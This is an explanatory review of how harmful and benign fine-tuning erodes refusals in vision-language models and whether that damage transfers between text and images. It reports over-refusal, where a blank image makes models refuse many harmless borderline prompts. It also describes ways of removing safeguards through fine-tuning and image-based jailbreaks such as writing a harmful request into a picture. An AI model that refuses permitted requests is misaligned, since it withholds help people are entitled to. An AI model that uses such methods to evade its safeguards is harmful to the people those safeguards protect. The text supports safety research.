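# Cross-modal transfer of harmful fine-tuning in multimodal models

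## How vision-language models are built, taught to refuse and fine-tuned

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers train VLMs, like other chat models, to decline requests for dangerous or abusive content. Anyone who can continue training a finished model can weaken those refusals, on purpose or by accident, and researchers have known this about text-only models since 2023. In a VLM, a single component writes the answers to both kinds of input, so further training on one input modality (text or images) may also change the model's behaviour in the other. This effect is called cross-modal transfer. For example, further training on pictures might make a VLM more likely to answer a harmful question typed without any picture, and further training on text alone might change how it responds to pictures.

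### From pixels to an answer

Gemma 3 4B is a small model that Google DeepMind released with downloadable weights in 2025. Suppose a user gives it a photograph of a restaurant bill and types a question about the tip. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the photograph is first resized to 896 by 896 pixels. It then enters the vision encoder, a network of 417 million parameters called SigLIP, which turns pixels into vectors that summarise what is in the picture. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the encoder cuts the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches then reduces the grid to 16 by 16, leaving 256 vectors.

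A projector, which in Gemma 3 is a linear map, converts each of those vectors to the width that the language model uses for its own tokens (the word-pieces into which it splits text). The 256 image tokens then join the tokens of the typed question in one sequence. The language backbone, a stack of 34 transformer blocks, processes the whole sequence with the same weights and generates the answer token by token. Attention works slightly differently for the two kinds of token. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes, image tokens can attend to one another in both directions, whereas a text token in a decoder of this type attends only to what came before it.

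| Part of Gemma 3 4B | Parameters | Text-only request | Request with an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 417 million | idle | active |
| Projector | one linear map | idle | active |
| Token embeddings (backbone) | 675 million | active | active |
| Rest of the backbone | 3,209 million | active | active |

The model therefore uses about 90% of its parameters for every answer, and the remaining 10% or so only when there is an image. None of its parameters are used only for text-only requests.

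Google DeepMind kept the Gemma 3 vision encoder frozen (its weights did not change) while training the language model, whereas another group trained the encoder and language model of its open VLM, InternVL3, together (*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, 2026). Freezing is common, but *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes the evidence on whether it is the better choice as mixed. A few recent models have no vision encoder. In the 12B Gemma 4 model, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), a projection with 35 million parameters feeds raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels straight into the language model, so the image-only share of parameters falls to about 0.3%. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) names Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, as a second large open model without an encoder.

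A model's training history matters as well as its architecture. An adapted VLM starts as a finished language model, often one that already refuses harmful requests. Its developers attach an encoder and a projector, then apply visual instruction tuning, which trains the model on images paired with questions and answers. A natively multimodal model is trained on both images and text from pre-training onward. Gemma 3 4B is natively multimodal because its pre-training data included both.

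### How refusal is trained

After pre-training, a language model can continue text but does not reliably refuse requests. Developers usually teach it to refuse in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on harmful requests paired with refusals and many ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare candidate answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Google DeepMind used both steps for Gemma 3, after filtering unsafe material out of the pre-training data, but did not publish how much of the safety data contained images.

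D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) write in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* that VLMs typically inherit their safety from the language backbone and get little safety training of their own, because unsafe image-and-text examples are much harder to collect than unsafe text. They are summarizing common practice without counting models, and practice varies. Researchers often use public datasets such as VLGuard and SPA-VL for multimodal safety training. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 on both text and image inputs, with external safety filters switched off, and reported minimal policy violations in either. Still, when a VLM is adapted from a language model, much of the refusal training may have finished before the network received any images.

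### Fine-tuning, harmful and benign

Fine-tuning is more training on a smaller dataset. Each example consists of an input and a target answer, and the procedure looks for a change Δθ to the existing weights θ that makes the target answers more probable. For a VLM one can write this as minimising, over all examples, the sum of

−log p(answer | image, question; θ + Δθ).

For text-only training the image drops out. In both cases the target is text, and the backbone produces it.

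Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory, so many researchers prefer low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, B and A, for each chosen weight matrix W. The model then computes with W + BA. If W is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is called the rank, so the number of trained values drops from d × k to r × (d + k). With the dimensions that *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* gives for Gemma 3 4B, one large matrix in each block is 2,560 × 10,240 and holds about 26.2 million weights. LoRA at rank 16 trains 204,800 values for it, under 1% of that number. Adding BA can still change every entry of the matrix the model uses, so training few values does not guarantee a small change in behaviour.

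Whoever runs the training also chooses which parts of the model to train. They can freeze the encoder and train the projector and backbone, attach LoRA matrices to only some layers, or train the whole model. Two experiments that are both called "image fine-tuning" may therefore have changed quite different weights.

Harmful fine-tuning uses examples in which the model gives harmful answers, while benign fine-tuning uses ordinary task data without harmful answers, such as a company might collect to improve a model at its own work. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested both on two text models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and counted the share that received a 5. Ten harmful examples raised that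 share from 1.8% to 88.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% in Llama-2; with a hundred examples, the figures were 91.8% and 80.0%. Benign data did less damage. One pass over Alpaca, a general-purpose instruction dataset, raised the share from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. LLaVA-Instruct, a visual instruction dataset, had a comparable effect on Llama-2. Qi and colleagues offered two possible reasons for the benign result, forgetting of the earlier safety training and an inherent tension between being helpful and being harmless, but did not decide between them.

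Both models are long out of date, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. The distinction is also less clear than the two labels suggest. A person with bad intentions can use data that look clean. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that none of the moderation tools they tried flagged, and training on these raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. Harmful data can also do more than remove refusals. Fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset can cause broad bad behaviour, which is called emergent misalignment.

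### Training in one modality, testing in another

With two modalities to train on and two to test on, there are four combinations.

| Further training on | Tested with text-only requests | Tested with requests that include an image |
|---|---|---|
| Text | within text (the 2023 work on text models) | transfer from text to images |
| Images | transfer from images to text | within images |

The usual measure in each cell is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. Experimenters need to measure ASR for both columns before and after training, because a VLM may start out less safe with images than without them.

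Results in the whole bottom row are hard to interpret because training "on images" always includes text. Each picture comes with a typed question and a typed answer, which the model learns to write. If the model then becomes less likely to refuse harmful text-only requests, the pictures may have played no part. A careful study therefore repeats the training on the same questions and answers with the pictures removed or blanked out, and compares the results.

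The off-diagonal cells are the ones that concern transfer, and a single number can describe how strong it is:

transfer ratio = rise in ASR in the untrained modality ÷ rise in ASR in the trained modality.

Suppose fine-tuning a VLM on harmful image data raises its ASR from 10% to 60% on requests with images and from 5% to 30% on text-only requests. These are rises of 50 and 25 percentage points, so the transfer ratio is 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5. A ratio of 0 would mean that the text-only ASR had not changed, and a ratio of 1 would mean that it had changed as much as the ASR on requests with images. The ratio can exceed 1, and it can be negative if training in one modality makes the other safer.

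The ratio can mislead when the trained modality's ASR starts near its ceiling. If the invented model's ASR with images instead rose from 80% to 95% during training, while its text-only ASR again rose from 5% to 30%, the ratio would be 25 ÷ 15, or about 1.7, even though text-only safety had declined by the same amount as before. The two columns also usually rely on different sets of test questions, which vary in difficulty. The ratio is therefore informative only alongside the four rates used to calculate it.

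### Where the harm lies

"A harmful request with an image" covers several situations, and a model can be safe in one and unsafe in another.

The harm may be in the text, as when a user attaches a holiday photograph to a plainly dangerous written question. The picture adds nothing, so a model that refuses the question without the picture should refuse it here too. If it does not, the mere presence of an image has interfered with refusal.

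The harm may instead be in the image, while the text is innocuous. Sometimes the image shows something unsafe, as when D'Incà and colleagues asked models to caption unsafe images. In other cases, the image contains a written request. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack called FigStep, which rephrases a harmful request and puts it into the image as text, so a refusal has to depend on what the model reads there.

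Text and an image can also be harmless separately but harmful together, which Li and colleagues list among the risks peculiar to multimodal systems. For example, "How do I make one of these?" is an innocent question next to a picture of a cake but a dangerous one next to a picture of a bomb. The dataset *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) isolates this effect by pairing the same written question with different images, so that one version is safe to answer and the other is not. It was built because VLMs sometimes overlook a dangerous detail in an image and sometimes refuse because of a harmless one. To handle such combinations safely, a model must work out what the request means before it can decide whether to refuse, so a failure may come from misunderstanding the request.

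### Who can fine-tune a VLM

Anyone with a model's weights and suitable hardware can fine-tune it. Google DeepMind released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits modification, and had acknowledged in its Gemma 3 report that releasing weights is irreversible. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), a study of everyday safety, used LoRA to fine-tune open VLMs of 7 to 11 billion parameters on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. Its fine-tuning added safety training, but harmful fine-tuning uses the same kind of computation. Users of open weights can also choose which parts of the model to freeze, and can inspect the network afterwards.

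Customers of a hosted service upload data, and the provider trains the model and keeps the weights. OpenAI opened its service to image data on 1 October 2024, and its *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024) told developers that as few as 100 images could improve GPT-4o on visual tasks. According to OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning* guide, the company scans the data before training to remove images with people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs, then tests the trained model in 13 safety categories and blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail. The guide does not specify whether those tests include images, which would matter a good deal if damage can transfer between modalities.

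OpenAI is now closing this service. According to its deprecations page, organisations that had never run fine-tuning lost the ability to start on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, the same has applied to any organisation that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the only model open to vision fine-tuning, shuts down on 14 January 2027, along with its fine-tuned versions. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Foundry platform, announced a longer schedule for customers already fine-tuning GPT-4o there. They can train models until at least the end of September 2026 and run deployed ones until 31 March 2027.

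## What shared weights predict about transfer

Fine-tuning only a VLM's vision encoder and projector cannot change its answers to text-only requests, because those requests use neither component. Transfer from images to text therefore requires training the backbone. The architecture places no such limit on transfer from text to images. Once the backbone changes, the amount of transfer to expect depends on how similar image and text inputs are by the time they reach a given layer.

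### One training step in one layer

Take a single linear layer, y = Wx, where x is the vector of activations going in and y the vector coming out. Training on an image example produces a loss L and a vector δ = ∂L/∂y, the direction in which moving the output would raise the loss fastest. The gradient with respect to the weights is δxᵀ, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes them by

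ΔW = −η δ xᵀ.

For a text input x', the layer's output then moves by

Δy' = ΔW x' = −η δ (x·x').

The image example determines the direction in which the text output moves. The text input affects only the size and sign of that movement, through the dot product x·x'. If the two inputs are orthogonal, the text output does not move.

Suppose all activation vectors have length 1, two image inputs typically have a cosine of 0.8, and an image input and a text input have a cosine of 0.2. A step on one image example then moves the output for another image by 0.8 η|δ| and the output for a text input by 0.2 η|δ|, a quarter as far.

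Whether this makes a harmful answer more likely depends on the direction too. If δ' is the corresponding vector for a harmful text example, the loss on that example changes, to first order, by

ΔL' ≈ −η (δ·δ')(x·x').

The similarity of the inputs is therefore multiplied by the similarity of the demanded changes in output. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) use a compressed form of this product, summed over layers, to score how similarly two training examples would change a model. They also note that for a real sequence, a layer's gradient is a sum of outer products, one for each token position.

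That sum matters for VLMs because, in the late layers, the update from an image example comes mostly from text positions. The loss covers only the answer tokens, and nothing computed at image positions in the last block's feed-forward layers can reach the answer. Those positions therefore receive no gradient, and the update to these layers comes entirely from positions where the model is predicting text. Image positions do contribute in earlier blocks, where answer tokens can still attend to them. The late layers could therefore carry a change from one modality to the other even if image and text tokens were perfectly orthogonal.

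The δ term also helps explain why harmful data has such a strong effect. At the model's final output, δ is each token's predicted probability minus its target value (1 for the correct token, 0 for the rest). Suppose an aligned model gives 90% to the first word of a refusal and 5% to the first word of the harmful answer in the training data. The entries for those words are 0.90 and −0.95. For an ordinary caption whose first word the model already predicted with 90% confidence, the entry for that word is only −0.10. The large push away from refusal is nearly the same with or without a preceding picture.

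Benign data can also cause large weight updates when its answers begin differently from how the model would have begun them. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found large gradients on the first answer tokens when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on summarisation and database queries. They suggest that these updates may over-generalise and disrupt refusals.

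### Limits of the calculation

Refusal behaves more like a switch, so a quarter of the movement does not mean a quarter of the harm. If refusal leads compliance by 2 units on both kinds of request, training that moves image outputs by 4 units and text outputs by 1 makes the model comply only with requests that include an image, for a transfer ratio of 0. Tripling the movement to 12 and 3 units, with the same overlap, makes it comply with both kinds, for a ratio of 1.

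Small overlaps can also add up. Suppose each of 100 image examples has a dot product of size 0.2 with some text input. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel and leave a total of about 2. If the examples all share a component with the text input and push the output in a common direction, the total is 20. Harmful examples plausibly push the output in a common direction, since they all replace a refusal with an answer. The learning rate scales all these contributions, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding that larger learning rates, along with smaller batches, generally did more damage in benign fine-tuning.

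A similar calculation applies to LoRA. B usually starts at zero and A at random values, so the first step changes only B, and the text output moves by −η δ (Ax·Ax'), where the dot product is between inputs that A has reduced to r numbers. A suitably scaled random projection preserves dot products on average, so low rank alone does not separate the modalities. At rank 16, however, the random error in any one layer is about 0.25, larger than the cosine of 0.2 in the example. Rank also limits how many independent directions an update can use, but a general shift from refusal to compliance might need only one.

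Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that LoRA mainly delays the damage to safety. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text model, on benign Alpaca data. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 6.2% before fine-tuning. With 100 examples, ASR was 75.4% after full fine-tuning and 2.4% after rank-32 LoRA. With 5,000 examples, it was 71.2% after full fine-tuning and 44.8% after LoRA. The LoRA runs also used a different learning rate and batch size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rank.

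The derivation's most basic limit is that it describes only one step from the starting weights. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that unrelated fine-tuning can miss the few directions that matter for safety at first and still move into them later, because the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path. An initial miss is plausible because a random direction in a space of n parameters has only about d/n of its squared length inside any given d-dimensional subspace, which is negligible when n is in the billions and d is small. Under their conditions, movement into the safety directions early in training grows at least with the square of training time, and the loss of safety with the fourth power. The main proof idealises the starting model as optimal for the safety skill in question, but zero overlap at the first step still does not guarantee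 that fine-tuning will preserve safety.

### Does similarity predict the loss of safety?

Researchers have tested the general idea on text-only models, mostly by asking whether data that resembles harmful data does more damage. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, started from the same first-order approximation. They ranked benign Alpaca examples by how much more their gradients resembled those of harmful answers than those of refusals to the same requests. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100 raised its ASR from 0% to 66.5%, compared with 13.0% for 100 random examples. Ranking by similarity of hidden states (the model's internal activations) instead gave 71.0%.

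These results support the argument, but the method was inconsistent. When He and colleagues left refusals out of the comparison, the least similar examples did slightly more damage (53.1%) than the most similar (46.6%). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the hidden-state ranking was reversed, with 18.3% for the top 100 and 47.3% for the bottom. In the derivation's terms, hidden states capture something like x·x' and leave out δ·δ', so we should expect some failures. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) also reports more damage when fine-tuning data resembles the original safety-training data in representation space, even if the fine-tuning data is entirely benign. Later work has used proximity to select audio data in a similar way.

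Reddy and colleagues removed 20% of Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples, choosing the examples whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. They then trained three small models on the rest. The success rate of an optimised attack fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. Removing the 20% that a language model judged least safe by content hardly helped (the rates were 47.3%, 39% and 46%), so the gradients carried information that was not visible in the content.

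Gradients were much less informative about emergent misalignment, and measuring them before training would not have given much warning of it. Reddy and colleagues compared insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment when models are trained on it, with matched secure code. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure example had the gradient closer to harmful outputs 43.1% of the time before a Mistral model was trained on the insecure code and 86.5% of the time after, where chance is 50%. For a Qwen model, the figure rose from 55.2% to 60.4%.

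Fine-tuning data also does not need to be unusually similar to harmful data to make a model less safe. When Guo and colleagues applied the ranking method of He and colleagues to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning on the 100 examples least similar to harmful data still produced an attack success rate of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the x·x' term in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They measured how much test and training prompts shared a subspace before LoRA fine-tuning, then checked whether their activations shifted in similar directions afterwards. At the last prompt token in layer 32 of 64, prior overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in a fitted curve, averaged over three set-ups, while overlap with random directions accounted for about 3%. At layer 64, prior overlap accounted for only 26%.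 This is good evidence that overlap matters and that its importance depends on depth, but the models all came from one family, and the study measured shifts in activations, not ASR.

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect less transfer from images. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained models to answer harmless requests that the models had initially refused, and tested when this made the models answer harmful requests too. In two conditions with similar initial refusal rates on the training requests (94% and 91%), ASR after training was 5% when a superficial cue marked the training inputs and 69% when it did not. An image could be such a cue, since every example in an image dataset has one. A model might learn to comply when an image is present without changing how it responds to text alone.

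Dissimilar weight changes do not imply weak transfer, though. Wang and colleagues compared the updates that two explicitly harmful datasets produced in one type of attention matrix and found a cosine similarity of just 0.26.

### Three ways safety could be organised

The derivation says that some transfer is likely if the backbone changes, but it cannot say what the backbone has learned. Refusing requires a model to recognise that a request is harmful and then to produce a refusal. There are three simple possibilities for how a VLM does this:

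- One mechanism: the same computation recognises harm in text and images and triggers refusal.
- Separate mechanisms: each modality has its own recognition and its own route to refusal.
- Shared refusal step: the model recognises harm separately in text and images, but both routes feed the same step that produces a refusal.

The table gives the expected effect of further training, whether it damages safety or improves it.

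| Trained on → tested on | One mechanism | Separate mechanisms | Shared refusal step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text → text | Safety changes | Safety changes | Safety changes |
| Text → images | Changes about as much | Little change | Damage to the refusal step carries over; protection helps only with harm the model can recognise in images |
| Images → text | Changes about as much | Little change | Damage to the refusal step carries over; protection helps only with harm the model can recognise in text |
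| Images → images | Safety changes | Safety changes | Safety changes |

If image training changed the backbone and greatly raised ASR with images but left text-only ASR unchanged, even after longer training, that would be evidence against a single mechanism. A rise in text-only ASR after training in which only the images were harmful would be evidence against separate mechanisms. This second test needs the control without images and a check on general ability. Guo and colleagues' Llama model fell from 68.6% to 28.0% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, after full fine-tuning on 5,000 benign examples, and a model that degraded may have lost far more than its refusals.

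Two results would count against a shared refusal step: damage shown to disable refusal in one modality but not the other, and text-only safety training that makes a model refuse harmful images it could not previously recognise as harmful.

Guo and colleagues offer some support for separating recognition from refusal, though only within text. After 100 benign examples had broken a model's refusals, ten safety examples brought ASR back to 0%. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase, with no further training, cut ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. Repairs this small suggest that the models still had much of what they needed to refuse. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one also restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had over compliant ones. This is weaker evidence, because only a normalisation and the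 output matrix follow that layer, so the copy almost had to reproduce the safe model's answer.

If there is a shared refusal step, damage and protection should transfer differently. Suppose a model answers harmfully whenever it does not refuse, and refuses only if it recognises the harm and the refusal step then works. These numbers are invented:

| State of the model | Recognises harm in text | Recognises harm in images | Refuses once it recognises harm | Text-only ASR | ASR with images |
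|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95% | 60% | 90% | 14.5% | 46% |
| After harmful text training | 95% | 60% | 30% | 71.5% | 82% |
| After safety training on text instead | 100% | 60% | 100% | 0% | 40% |

Harmful training damages the refusal step, which text and image inputs share, so the attack success rate (ASR) rises by 57 points on text and 36 on images, a transfer ratio of about 0.63. Safety training on text can perfect the refusal step, but it cannot teach the model to recognize harmful content it misses in images, and ASR with images stays at 40%. By the same reasoning, a few text-only safety examples could restore image refusals to their level before the harmful training, but not much beyond it. Damage could still stay within one modality if training impaired recognition in that modality and left the refusal step intact.

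This hypothesis can be made to fit many outcomes after the fact, so a fair test has to measure recognition separately, for example by asking the model to label requests as harmful or harmless before and after training. Experimenters would also have to count refusals of harmless images, because text-only safety training might make refusal so easy to trigger that the model refuses more images of every kind. That would lower the attack success rate even if the model recognized harm no better than before.

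## What refusals depend on before any further fine-tuning

In an unmodified VLM, the typed request usually influences refusal more than the picture does. The picture still matters, and in some models even a blank one changes the answer. These effects are part of the baseline for any test of transfer.

### Typed requests, harmful scenes and pictures of text

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how ten open VLMs respond to harmful requests before searching for the neurons behind refusal. The models have 2 to 32 billion parameters; six were adapted to be multimodal and four are natively multimodal. The researchers made 24 versions of each of 472 harmful requests by combining eight image conditions with three kinds of typed question.

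The typed question was the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, or a fixed neutral instruction that stated that the image showed an activity and asked for the steps to perform it. The image conditions were no image, a white square, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful scene related to the request, and a picture of the harmful request written out, in three styles. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a refusal. For harmful requests, it counted answers that gave only warnings as refusals.

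Refusal rates for seven of the models, in per cent, were:

| Model | Harmful request, no image | Harmful request, harmful scene | Harmless question, no image | Harmless question, ordinary photo | Harmless question, harmful scene | Harmless question, written request | Neutral instruction, harmful scene | Neutral instruction, written request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 3.5 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 32.1 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
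| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 6.1 | 37.1 | 41.6 | 59.9 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.1 | 2.0 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 42.9 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 2.4 | 10.8 | 17.5 | 10.6 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 19.4 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 1.8 | 19.2 | 17.4 | 32.1 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

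When the harmful request was typed, five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the time in every image condition. A harmful scene cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusals from 90.7% to 76.9%, and in about half of the cases that changed from refusal to compliance, the model mentioned the image before complying. With an ordinary photograph, it refused 90.9% of the time, so the presence of an image alone does not explain the drop. Qwen3-VL-2B, by contrast, refused more often with any image than with none.

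The text-only refusal rates are high partly because Li and colleagues kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. A broader set of harmful requests would probably have given lower rates. The selection also leaves more room for an image to reduce refusals than to increase them.

When a harmless question accompanied an image of a harmful scene, nine of the ten models refused in fewer than 26% of cases. Even these rates overstate the effect of the harmful content, because several models refused almost as often when the image was an ordinary photograph. The low rates are not a safety failure, since the question was unrelated to the image and answering it did no harm.

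The neutral instruction is a better test of image-grounded safety because it turns the scene into a request for help with a harmful activity. Nine of the ten models refused it at least half the time. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on the text a model can read and not on the visual harm, but these rates seem too high to fit that conclusion. Most of the models seem able to react to a harmful scene when the question makes it relevant. Confirming this would require the refusal rate for ordinary photographs with the same instruction, but the published tables include ordinary photographs only for the other two questions.

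Under the neutral instruction, all ten models refused more often when the image contained the written request than when it showed the scene. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models reading the words and treating them much like typed text. That is plausible, but a written request is also more explicit than a picture of a related scene, so the images differ in harmfulness as well as format.

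Refusals of written text also vary widely with the model and the task. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) showed 18 VLMs pictures of harmful written instructions and asked only for a description of the image. GPT-5 and Pixtral-12B refused 2.8% of the time, and GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the time. When the instructions were harmless, every model except Llama 4 Scout refused less than 2% of the time. Ren and colleagues prefer a careful description with a warning to a refusal. Describing an instruction is different from following it, so a low refusal rate on this kind of task is weak evidence of what the model would do if the user asked it to carry the instruction out.

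*Text2VLM* (Downer, Craven and colleagues, 2025) came closer to changing only the modality. The team took harmful prompts from text datasets, moved the key words into an image as a numbered list, and left placeholders in the typed prompt. Refusals fell in all four models they tested (two sizes each of LLaVA-1.6 and VILA-1.5, both now old), most clearly on medical requests. The models also had trouble following the new format even when the prompt was harmless, so poor reading may explain part of the change. The conversion also shortened prompts of more than 200 characters, and it left at least one harmful concept in the typed text in 20 of 80 cases the team checked by hand.

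### The effect of a blank image

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, sent models identical typed prompts with and without a plain white image. They used 100 each of neutral instructions, borderline prompts (harmless questions that sound dangerous) and harmful requests. The white image raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals of borderline prompts from 12% to 63%, while its refusals of neutral instructions stayed at 2%.

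| Model | Refusals of neutral prompts, without → with white image | Refusals of borderline prompts | ASR on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2% → 5% | 53% → 82% | 2% → 1% |
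| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% → 2% | 38% → 37% | 4% → 7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 1% → 3% | 48% → 55% | 5% → 2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% → 1% | 4% → 2% | 48% → 81% |

The table's figures for hosted models come from borderline prompts that covered only deception and harassment. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 300 prompts from ten topics on the three hosted models whose results had changed. The effects were slightly larger, with rises of 52, 36 and 35 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, respectively.

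Most of the affected models behave as if their threshold for refusing were lower. They start refusing prompts that were just below the threshold, but still refuse those they already refused and still answer those far below it. This would explain why the effect is hard to see in Li and colleagues' factorial test, which also included Qwen3-VL-8B. In that test, a blank image raised the model's refusal rate from 97.0% to 98.5% on harmful requests and from 2.0% to 5.3% on harmless questions. On borderline prompts, Zhang and colleagues measured a rise of 28 to 32 points in three separate runs.

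The white image made harmful answers more common in two older open models. The attack success rate rose from 48% to 81% for Pixtral-12B and from 37% to 76% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The other open models showed no reliable change. Gemma 3 12B's refusals of borderline prompts rose from 4% to 13%, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Adding a white image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals from 54% to 86%, and the extra length does not explain the rise. The image took up 2,306 tokens, but when Zhang and colleagues added 2,310 tokens of irrelevant text instead, refusals stayed at 54%. In some models, details that ought to be irrelevant also changed how often they refused. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 22 points more often with a black image than with a white one of the same size. Telling the three affected hosted models to ignore the image removed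 only 6 to 12 points of the rise. One possible cause is that images accompanied risky requests unusually often during safety training, but nobody can establish that from the models' answers alone.

The effect complicates any estimate of transfer. Suppose that training on ordinary image tasks removes Qwen3-VL-8B's extra caution about attached images. Its refusal rate with images would then fall towards its text-only rate, which would not change. The transfer ratio would be close to 0, but this would not show that the two modalities have separate safety mechanisms. The model would have lost only its reaction to attached images, and both modalities could still share everything else about refusal.

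### When the question repeats the image's harm

A model can pass many tests of image safety without using the image. If a picture of a gun comes with a typed question about using a gun illegally, the question alone is enough to justify a refusal. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, call this visual safety information leakage. In their notation, a safety judge J gives the same verdict on the question T alone as on the question with its image I:

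J(T, I) = J(T) = unsafe.

They applied this check to four multimodal safety benchmarks, with a version of Llama Guard 3 as the judge. In each benchmark, between 0.27% and 0.91% of the pairs were unsafe only because of the image. The judge rated just 31% of the pairs in one benchmark as unsafe, so it may have missed some harm that depended on the image. Still, the result suggests that these benchmarks mostly measure how models respond to harmful text with an image attached.

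Hu and colleagues then built a benchmark of 2,241 image-question pairs. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful questions until the wording was innocuous, and matched them with images that supply the missing context. Qwen2-VL-7B gave safe answers to 87.2% of SafeBench, one of the leaky benchmarks, but to only 13.8% of the new one. LLaVA-1.5-7B dropped from 50.6% to 6.6%. Among hosted models, GPT-4o answered 21.4% of the new benchmark safely and Gemini 1.5 Pro 49.8%. Leakage may not explain the whole gap, because the new benchmark also used a different judge and often contains subtler dangers, such as children handling a kitchen appliance.

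In fine-tuning studies, leakage can make damage appear to transfer between modalities when it hasn't. If harmful text training weakened only a model's response to harmful words, a leaky image benchmark would still show a large drop in safety, because its questions contain those words. The experimenter would in effect have measured text safety twice, and would wrongly conclude that the damage had spread to images.

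### When there is little refusal to lose

Training can only remove refusals that a model already gives. In the factorial test, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 79.2% of harmful requests given as plain text, but only 10.4% of harmful scenes shown with the neutral instruction. If harmful text training removed all its refusals for both text and images and, for simplicity, every answer it did not refuse was harmful, ASR would rise by 79.2 points on text and 10.4 points on images, giving a transfer ratio of 0.13. The same total loss in Qwen3.5-9B, which initially refused 99.6% on text and 93.4% on images, would give a ratio of 0.94. The ratios differ only because the models started with different refusal rates.

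Downer and colleagues found this floor effect in their own data. Their models already refused so few of the typed requests about cyberattacks and hate speech that moving the key words into an image could not reduce refusals much further.

Experimenters can partly correct for a floor effect by reporting the share of initial refusals that training removed, which would be 100% for both models in the example. But when the starting refusal rate is low, that share is calculated from few cases (about 49 of 472 for GLM). Choosing models and requests with moderate starting refusal rates in both modalities is safer.

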